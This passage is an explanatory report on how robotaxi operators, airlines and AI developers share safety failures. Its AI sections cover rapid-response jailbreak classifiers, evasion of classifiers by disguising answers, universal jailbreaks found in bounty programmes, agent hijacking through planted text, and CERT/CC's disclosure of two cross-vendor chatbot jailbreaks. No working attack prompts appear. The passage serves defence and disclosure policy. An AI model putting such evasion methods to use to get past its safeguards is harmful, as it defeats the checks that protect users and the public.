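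Recall filings can also come late. Waymo filed the tow-truck recall 67 days after the collisions and the school-bus recall 79 days after the first known event. The flood filing took only 16 days, perhaps because Waymo did not wait for a finished repair. Waymo also had no finished repair when it filed the first version of the construction-zone recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June. The remedy in that version was little more than a promise of better software, and Waymo supplied the details in July. Filing early and amending later is better for other companies because they can start testing their own cars as soon as they know what went wrong.

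Crash reports arrive sooner. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that involve driverless cars or certain driver-assistance systems. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended this to five days and set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for the minor driverless crashes that companies report monthly. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA.

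The longer deadline probably makes little difference to rivals, since few could change their software in four days. The larger problem is that the order covers only crashes. A car doesn't trigger a report if it passes a school bus without hitting anybody or drives through an empty construction zone. Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls since 2025 were near misses or simple violations, which the order was not designed to collect. That helps explain why a news report, rather than the reporting system, led to NHTSA's school-bus investigation.

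NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of what happened. These are close to the details that AI developers say they need to fix a reported flaw. Without them, a rival can learn where a crash happened and how fast the car was going, but often not what the car got wrong. In 2025 Waymo's descriptions were generally public, while Tesla's descriptions of its robotaxi crashes were not.

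In response to the school-bus affair, Developments Today argues that regulators and the public will want to know how to measure and audit a company's claims about learning. A useful audit would need to count both the failures and the times that cars met a stopped school bus, before and after each update, so that anyone could calculate a failure rate. It would also need to separate failures with different causes. Waymo must have much of this information already, since its engineers noticed the problem from a rising rate.

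A more practical way to pass on a driving failure is to turn it into a scenario, a machine-readable description of the road, the vehicles and people on it, and how they move. Another company can run its own software through the scenario without seeing the first company's code. A scenario is close to a test on the ladder of things a sender can pass on. The standards body ASAM maintains a common format called OpenSCENARIO. In 2021, the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI launched Safety Pool, a shared library of scenarios for testing automated vehicles.

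A scenario for the school-bus failure would be simple to write. A bus stops and extends its stop arm, the car waits behind it, and the car fails the test if it moves before the arm retracts. The test would catch the failure whatever the cause, provided the simulation includes the faulty part of the system. Many simulations give the driving software a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. These could reveal that a car misjudges what the bus driver intends, but not that it fails to detect the stop arm in low sun. A recall doesn't oblige a company to contribute a scenario, so a library of scenarios depends on what its members choose to share.

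British, European and United Nations rules put more weight on continuing supervision. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a manufacturer to monitor its cars in use, deal with safety gaps and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. A 2022 EU regulation sets similar reporting duties for fully automated vehicles. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame.

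These duties cover events other than crashes more readily than the American order does, but companies still report mainly to an authority. A rival benefits only if the authority turns the report into a warning or a new requirement. The British inspectors look the most promising here, because their purpose is to find lessons. It is too early to judge them, since the government does not plan to have the full system in force until 2027.

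### How airlines came to warn each other

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a Virginia mountainside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no established way to get that warning to TWA's pilots.

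The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system, which has operated since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts remove the details that identify people, send out alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database, where any airline can read them. The FAA gives people a strong incentive to report: someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

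A second programme deals with evidence that no pilot may have noticed. In 2007 the FAA launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to which airlines contribute flight-recorder data and staff reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and combines them so that members see industry-wide results without seeing each other's records. An airline can learn, for example, that its crews receive more ground-proximity warnings at a certain airport than other airlines' crews do, which means it needs to look at its own training. If every airline has trouble there, the approach itself may need changing.

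ASRS and ASIAS meet different needs, and a robotaxi industry would want both. In an ASRS report, a pilot can explain why somebody made a mistake, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how common the mistake is, because people choose whether to send one. The recorder data in ASIAS give much better rates but often don't show why the mistakes happened. Waymo has both kinds of information about its own cars, while its competitors have only what appears about those cars in public filings.

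Several conditions make the exchange work in aviation. The FAA keeps the data separate from enforcement by leaving it with NASA and MITRE, and it limits its own use of voluntary reports to punish people. Airlines also fly many of the same aircraft models into the same airports under the same procedures, so one airline's near miss is relevant to another. And there are enough airlines, flights and crews for a detailed report to stay anonymous.

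Robotaxi operators largely lack protection from penalties for what they report. An operator that volunteers a list of near misses may be giving a regulator grounds for a recall or a ban. Companies should not be allowed to hide dangerous behaviour, and California had good reason to act on repeated entries into construction zones. But voluntary reports should go to someone other than the official who can take a company's cars off the freeway. Aviation has both compulsory accident investigations and voluntary reporting, and robotaxis could too.

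The technical obstacle to sharing failures is smaller than it looks. Robotaxi companies can seldom use each other's repairs because their sensors and software differ, but they could use each other's tests because their cars all have to deal with the same school buses, cones and police officers.

Carmakers and NHTSA already pool vehicle and crash data through a neutral third party, MITRE, in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, much as airlines pool theirs. The partnership has mostly studied how well driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking prevent crashes. It shows that competing carmakers will give sensitive data to a third party, at least for questions whose answers won't embarrass any particular company.

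Anonymity is harder to arrange for robotaxi operators than for airlines because there are so few of them. Dozens of airlines could have made an unstable approach to Chicago, but a description of a driverless car entering a freeway work zone in Phoenix nearly identifies the company. Removing the city and date would help, but it might also remove the details that made the case instructive. Sharing a test scenario avoids much of this problem, because a test with a stopped school bus works just as well without identifying the company whose car first failed it.

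## Updating safeguards from a few examples

Repairs are easier to share between language models than between robotaxis. Every company's chatbot takes in and produces text, so a filter that reads text can in principle guard any of them. Jailbreaks are therefore a good test of the premise that a finding can take a form that others can use. For the premise to hold, a developer must be able to turn a few examples of an attack into protection that also works at another company.

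According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google maintains that fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. How quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak depends largely on which part of the system the developer changes.

### Where a fix can go

| Place | Typical speed | Reach | Side effects |
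|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Weeks to months | Every product that moves to the new version | Can change unrelated behaviour, so the whole model needs retesting |
| A safeguard classifier | Hours to days | All traffic that the operator sends through it | Blocks some harmless requests and adds computing cost |
| A rule or filter | Minutes to hours | Only text close to a known pattern | Easy to evade by rewording |
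| The product around the model | Minutes to switch off a feature, months to redesign one | One product | Honest users lose the feature too |

Retraining a large model is so slow and expensive that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime*. A developer can retrain a separate classifier far more often, and needs to. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of data from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

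Weekly retraining cut the share of attacks the detector missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector was trained on its own earlier classifications, so nobody had to label new data. This works only while attacks change gradually, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

Sometimes the fault is in the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's early tests of its classifiers, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through, so retraining the classifier on that example would not have helped.

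### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and update their classifiers to block each kind soon after it appears, instead of looking for a defence that withstands every attack. Attackers had publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of release.

The developer first has to observe an attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak even after failing to stop it. In practice, developers learn of attacks from their own monitoring, paid outside testers, public forums and customers.

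A language model then writes variants of the attack, keeping its strategy but changing the harmful request. Peng and colleagues had the model make 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. Although some of the results were poor copies, a classifier retrained on the full set let about 1.3% of attacks succeed, compared with about 12% for one retrained without variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants made less difference than having more of them.

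Next, the developer retrains the classifier on the variants together with harmless requests. If the classifier sees a new style of writing only in attacks, it will learn to block the style. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes harmless examples in the same style to prevent this. For a new harmful subject, the system writes harmless requests about that subject. For example, if the classifier has been letting gambling advice through, the new training data include requests for material that discourages gambling.

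Before release, the developer checks how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Peng and colleagues adjusted their classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before. Their check was somewhat lenient, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection of chatbot conversations.

Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, Meta's openly released classifier, to protect models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral against six kinds of jailbreak. After one example of each kind, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for similar attacks and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar variants. Automatically written text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar ones than the classifier did.

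The researchers had chosen the unfamiliar variants themselves, and an attacker who can probe the updated classifier may find better ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test. The company took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break its classifiers. It trained on variants of the older half and tested on the newer half, and the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But all the prompts came from one testing programme, so many of the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones.

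Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though release could take days. It expected adjustments of this kind to take 1 to 10 days in many cases. The update also led the classifier to wrongly block 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%.

Ming and colleagues report results from a working product at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Their system updates a small classifier in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while the manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. But it needs at least 30 examples of each threat, and a person still has to confirm that the threat is real.

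*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a classifier needed a median of two training updates to reach its best protection against a new kind of attack, and that Llama Guard needed four. Both took longer on more complex attacks and often levelled off at weaker protection against them.

A developer that relies on rapid response should test the whole process, including the release of the patch. This is difficult if testers rarely find jailbreaks, because the process then rarely runs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which assumes that the developer patches its system every 24 hours, suggests making several variations of each jailbreak a tester finds and giving them to other testers. The developer can then see how much those testers get out of the model before the patch arrives.

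### Better classifiers and their cost

Rapid response works on an existing classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to build one from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses the list to write harmful and harmless examples, and other software translates, rephrases and disguises them. The developer trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data.

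Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the first version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% without classifiers to under 5%. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

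People can still get past such classifiers with enough effort. Anthropic reported that in a later public challenge, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the defence needs. They had found that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question, so they used an "exchange classifier" that reads both. Because this classifier needs more computation, they added a quick first check that passes only suspicious conversations to it. In the final system, this check is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal activity that adds almost no computation.

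| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.6 per 198,000, which is worse than the rate measured for the earlier design. Experts working outside the bounty programme also used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that lacked the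 probe.

Making a classifier more selective can take longer than making it stricter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use it for other subjects. It then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. An earlier update had made the same model's cybersecurity classifier stricter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the updated classifier blocked a reported jailbreak technique over 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests.

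### When false alarms outnumber attacks

Almost all requests to a popular chatbot are harmless, so even a very accurate filter can block far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them use a new jailbreak. A filter catches 95% of these attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Each day it stops 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 105 harmless requests per attack. The general formula is

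harmless requests blocked per attack stopped = f(1 − b) / (db),

where f is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, d is the share of attacks that it catches, and b is the share of all requests that are attacks.

If each mistaken block costs the company and the user a total of $1, the filter is worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevents more than about $105 of harm on average. Blocking help with a biological weapon easily meets that standard, but blocking an offensive joke probably doesn't.

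This is a particular problem for shared filters, because some companies see a given jailbreak more often than others. If the recipient sees it once a day instead of 100 times, the filter will block about 10,500 harmless requests for each attack it stops. Twenty filters, each wrongly blocking a different 0.1% of traffic, would together block about 200,000 harmless requests a day. A recipient therefore needs to test a shared filter on its own traffic.

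A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Fable 5 sends blocked biology requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers when their work requires it.

### What another developer can use

The simplest way to share a failure is to send an example of it. If one example is enough to start rapid response, the shared finding can be very short, and the recipient can generate variants that suit its own system. But an example is also a working attack, and one from real traffic may contain a user's private information.

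Synthetic data avoid the privacy problem, provided the original examples don't reappear in them. Sharma and colleagues note that they can also train different kinds of safeguard. This matters because another company couldn't use the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system, which is the part that takes the least compute. The probe reads the internal activity of one particular Claude model, and a rival's model has different internals. But the rival could train its own probe on the same data.

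Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to exchange such data routinely, with an independent organisation hosting shared collections for training classifiers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an information-sharing agreement that could support this, to the extent that it permits these uses of the data.

A developer can also share a finished classifier. Meta has released several generations of Llama Guard, which anyone can download and retrain. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content using a written policy supplied with it. A company can change what the models block by editing the policy, without retraining them. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that its models can be slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

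OpenAI developed these models with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit organisation launched in 2025 that provides free safety software. ROOST also runs a community where users of open safeguard models compare experiences. This is useful because a small company may have the model but not know how to write a good policy for it.

A borrowed classifier may work poorly in a new setting. Piet and colleagues tested Meta's PromptGuard, a ready-made jailbreak detector, on their collection. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month of the same collection missed 2.0%, and their continually retrained detector missed 0.2%. The comparison favours the two detectors trained on similar data, but a company choosing between a borrowed classifier and one trained on its own traffic faces the same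 difference. Attackers can also download an open classifier and practise against it in private.

Written policies are easy to share and reveal little about how to attack a system. Anthropic has published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow. It divides requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve attack or defence, and benign uses such as debugging. Another developer could turn these categories into training data or give them to a model that takes a written policy as input. But policies can't replace examples, because they describe which subjects are forbidden and don't show how attackers disguise their requests.

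Tests are probably the easiest of these to reuse, because a recipient can run them regardless of which safeguards it has. Ming and colleagues released nine test sets covering six new threats, in Chinese and English. Peng and colleagues published their benchmark, and Piet and colleagues published a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, with dates. But public tests lose value once developers train on them.

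There is little direct evidence that one developer's fix protects another developer's model. The closest comes from Peng and colleagues, who used Meta's classifier to protect models from three companies. But they didn't test whether a classifier trained on attacks against one of those models would also protect the others. That experiment would take few resources, and it would provide more evidence about the value of sharing than another test on a single company's system.

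### Why shared lists work for images

Internet companies have for years shared hashes, short codes calculated from files, to detect copies of known harmful material. When someone confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse, organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children can distribute its hash. Each company then calculates hashes for the images that users upload and looks for a match. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist images and videos, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism now runs.

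An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and similar tools therefore use perceptual hashes, which remain nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. Companies can exchange these hashes without sending each other the illegal images they were made from.

The method works because people keep circulating copies of the same material, and an altered copy still has to look much like the original. Editing does make the method harder to use. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video, though that is still few enough to list.

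A jailbreak is harmful because of its effect on a model, and many different wordings can have the same effect. Peng and colleagues showed that software can write a thousand variants from one example. A hash of the original would match none of them. Even when people copy a jailbreak word for word, they usually insert their own request, which changes the hash of the whole text. A company could match only the fixed part, which would take little computation and catch popular jailbreaks that people paste from websites.

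The closest thing to a perceptual hash for text is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents roughly what a passage means. Peng and colleagues tried a simple classifier based on embeddings. Its effectiveness fell more on unfamiliar variants than the retrained Llama Guard's did, so comparing meanings helps but doesn't solve the problem.

### Fixes that fail or never arrive

A patch can block the reported example without fixing its cause. Some attacks got past Anthropic's earlier classifier by disguising the meaning of an answer. Training the classifier on each new disguise would not have fixed the underlying problem, which was that it judged answers without seeing the questions. Anthropic expects to need weeks or months to address a fundamental weakness like this. Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work is right about these cases, but it is a poor reason to delay quick fixes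 for other jailbreaks.

Even a good patch may come too late to prevent harm. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response suits dangers that build up over many exchanges, and is much weaker when a single answer can do serious harm. Anthropic's plan depends on this distinction, because the company expected powerful, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That may be tolerable if building a weapon takes weeks of continual advice, but much less so if an AI agent can delete a company's files in one step.

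When a developer fixes a flaw by training a new version of a model, the fix doesn't reach customers who have pinned an old one. Businesses often build a product on a specific version and keep using it so that an update doesn't change results they have already tested. A developer that hosts the old version can still put a new classifier in front of it, which is another advantage of keeping the safeguard separate from the model.

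A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, along with a classifier to run beside it, but it can't recall or change the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old copy and leave the classifier off. Honest operators would usually install the fix if they heard about it, but the developer often doesn't know who they are.

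## Reporting a flaw to every maker it affects

Outsiders often find flaws before the makers do. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots has to decide whom to tell first. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the makers first and keeps the flaw from the public for a period called an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this arrangement as a compromise that came out of a long struggle between software companies and the people who found their bugs.

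A researcher could also publish everything at once, but then attackers learn of the flaw at the same time as the affected makers, before anyone has a fix. The researcher could instead sell the finding privately to a broker or a criminal, but the buyer usually wants the makers to stay ignorant. A third option is to report the flaw to one company under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). As in coordinated disclosure, the maker hears privately and can start on a fix. But an embargo has an end date and covers all the affected makers, whereas an NDA may last indefinitely and may forbid the researcher to warn another company with the same flaw.

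### How CERT/CC runs a case

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Researchers turn to it when they can't get an answer from a vendor or when a flaw affects too many vendors for one person to handle.

A case starts when someone submits a report through a form. CERT/CC staff check whether the report is correct and decide whether to accept it. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are busy. If they accept, they contact the vendor and set a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. They help the vendor develop and test a fix, and look for "downstream" vendors, companies that have built the flawed component into their own products. Where possible, those companies get the fix before the flaw is made public.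 One or two weeks before publication, the vendor and the researcher see a draft of the public notice, called a Vulnerability Note. The flaw may also get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to it by the same name.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not the vendors have a fix, so a vendor gains little by ignoring its messages. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also argues against keeping unfixed flaws secret, because researchers who see no responsible way to publish often do so anyway to force the vendor to act.

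Before publication, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products don't have the flaw. This makes sense for AI too, because an untested model may well share the problem. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had, say, a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% with eight recipients and 64% with fifty.

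### Two jailbreaks and eight products

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) is a rare public record of this process applied to chatbots. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many services with almost no change in wording. The note lists eight products affected by one jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other affected all of these except Meta AI.

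CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April. The first five companies therefore had 50 days' notice, slightly more than the standard period, but Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft, so it is unclear whether anyone warned the company.

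The note includes an answer only from DeepSeek. On 27 March the company wrote that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that it would keep improving its model's protection. Its entry accordingly reads "Not Affected" for one jailbreak and "Unknown" for the other, although the body of the note lists DeepSeek as affected by both. DeepSeek objected mainly to how the problem was classified and did not deny that the jailbreak worked.

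CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from any of the other six companies. Yet the note also says that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Perhaps some replied informally. The public learned that eight products had shared a weakness, but not which of them still had it.

The published note describes both techniques in general terms, without complete prompts. CERT/CC rated them as low in severity on their own but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. The note warned a ninth developer about the techniques and described them well enough to start testing, but the developer would still have to write its own test prompts.

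Still, a neutral party gave seven companies, most of them direct competitors, the same finding before the public received it. The two reporters would have found this hard to do alone. The follow-up was weak because nobody published evidence of who had fixed what.

### Why AI flaws fit the process badly

DeepSeek's answer points to a difficulty that software companies face less often. A vendor will rarely deny that a program has a bug if it lets a stranger read private files, but when a chatbot answers a question it arguably should have refused, the answer may be a flaw or a debatable response to an ambiguous request. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own process.

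One way to decide what counts as a flaw is to have the maker state in advance what the model is for. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of this at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received documents setting out a model's intended use and limits, and submitted reports with statistical evidence that the model fell short. Disputes went to an independent panel, so the maker wasn't judging complaints about its own work.

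Results also vary between runs. A software exploit usually works reliably on a given version or doesn't work at all, but a jailbreak might work once in ten tries. Companies have to decide how reliable an attack must be before they will look at it. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks an AI agent only if they work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but an attack's success rate is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. If an attacker plants text where 1,000 agents will read it and the attack works 20% of the time, it still hijacks about 200 of them.

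The same variation makes it hard to confirm a repair. Suppose an attack worked in 10% of tries before the fix. If the attack then fails ten times in a row, that is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because an unrepaired model would produce the same result about 35% of the time. A tester would need 29 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%, and those tries would cover only one wording of the attack.

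Embargoes normally end when a patch is ready, but a company can announce a fix in good faith while the researcher's method still works in part. A company can also change models that run on its own servers without visibly changing the version, and Longpre and colleagues note that an outsider may then be unable to reproduce the flaw at all.

Finally, nobody has a complete list of the affected products. A developer may sell one model in several versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' software. Ordinary software has some of this trouble too, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes unknown downstream vendors among the things that go wrong. But the owner of a flawed software library can at least ask who uses it. A jailbreak can affect rival models that share no code, and only testing will show which ones. Lauren McIlvenny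 of the Software Engineering Institute says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a reporter may spot a problem in one model but isn't checking all the other vendors for the same weakness.

### One report, many recipients

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors to address these problems. Reporters would fill in a standard form that identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it breaks. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the reporter would also say how often the bad output occurs, so that each recipient could choose its own threshold.

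The proposal asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, known as a safe harbour, and to run proper reporting programmes that cover safety problems as well as security ones. Longpre and Appel point out that many companies offer only an email address. This does little to help a reporter stay anonymous or follow the progress of a fix.

The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone involved in fixing the flaw, including training data suppliers, developers, sites that host models, and companies that build apps on them. It would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC does roughly the same work, but the center would count more kinds of problems as flaws and notify more people.

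Longpre and colleagues tried to build the first stage with FLARE-AI, their reporting form. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a system run by the research organisation MITRE. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

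In the consultation, reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing each reporter only the relevant ones. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

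The reporter then chooses recipients from dozens of developers, public bodies and databases, with the most likely ones already selected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of the reports, so a thief can't steal them all from one place.

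Developers have made only limited use of FLARE-AI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers advised on its design, and several of the organisations involved promised to connect to it. But when it launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Zhu and colleagues, for the rest it gave the reporter a finished report and a list of places to send it. The most useful connection so far is probably the one to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform, because CERT/CC staff can look for other affected vendors and arrange a common publication date.

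FLARE-AI's automatic suggestions depend on which systems the reporter names, so a researcher who has tried a jailbreak only on Claude may not think to include Google. Sending the same report to ten companies also doesn't get them to agree on when the reporter may publish. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### What the companies' programmes allow

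A better reporting form is of little use if the reporter has signed an agreement not to send the report to anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that many people who find jailbreaks were in this position. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and the bounties for those that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

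The published terms support most of this, but they differ a good deal, even within one company.

| Programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons-related bounty | Yes, from accepted applicants | No disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes, from anyone | No NDA and no payment; researchers may tell other vendors and must agree the timing of publication |
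| Anthropic's public bug bounty | No, but an email address takes them | No disclosure of a flaw before written confirmation |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | NDA on all findings under the GPT-5.5 terms |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Some, case by case | The flaw needs a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy |
| Google's AI bounty | No | Users report harmful content inside the product |

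OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions. Under the terms, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after GPT-5.5 testing ended on 27 July.

The terms do not mention jailbreaks that also work on a competitor's model. A cautious researcher would take "all findings" to include them, and would have to choose between collecting the reward and warning the competitor. A bounty that pays most for a universal jailbreak may therefore keep the most widely useful finding inside one company.

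Some secrecy is justified, because a working biology jailbreak could help someone build a weapon and the company needs time to block it. That is a reason to keep the prompt from the public, but not from another developer whose model has the same flaw. Nor does it explain why the researcher must keep quiet about a flaw after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Both work on testing safeguards and would gain from more open programmes, though their case rests largely on terms the companies wrote themselves.

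Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is more open, which makes the strict terms harder to defend. Anthropic set it up on HackerOne after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over the model's cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to that pressure. Another possible explanation is that a leaked answer about a biological weapon is more dangerous than one about hacking, and can't be patched. Even so, Anthropic could let researchers tell other developers about a biology jailbreak without letting them tell everyone.

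The terms of Anthropic's public bug bounty, dated May 2026, already contain something close to the necessary clause. They forbid researchers to reveal a flaw in Anthropic's services without its written permission, but allow them to report similar flaws to other organisations. A researcher could therefore tell a competitor about the competitor's flaw without mentioning Anthropic's. However, the terms were written for faults in code and infrastructure, and the programme directs jailbreak reports elsewhere.

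Companies also limit their programmes to keep the work manageable. Anthropic invited only a limited group to its first jailbreak bounty in 2024, saying this would let it refine its process and answer submissions promptly. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or get it to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. That seems reasonable, since paying for such reports would leave less time for those about dangerous flaws.

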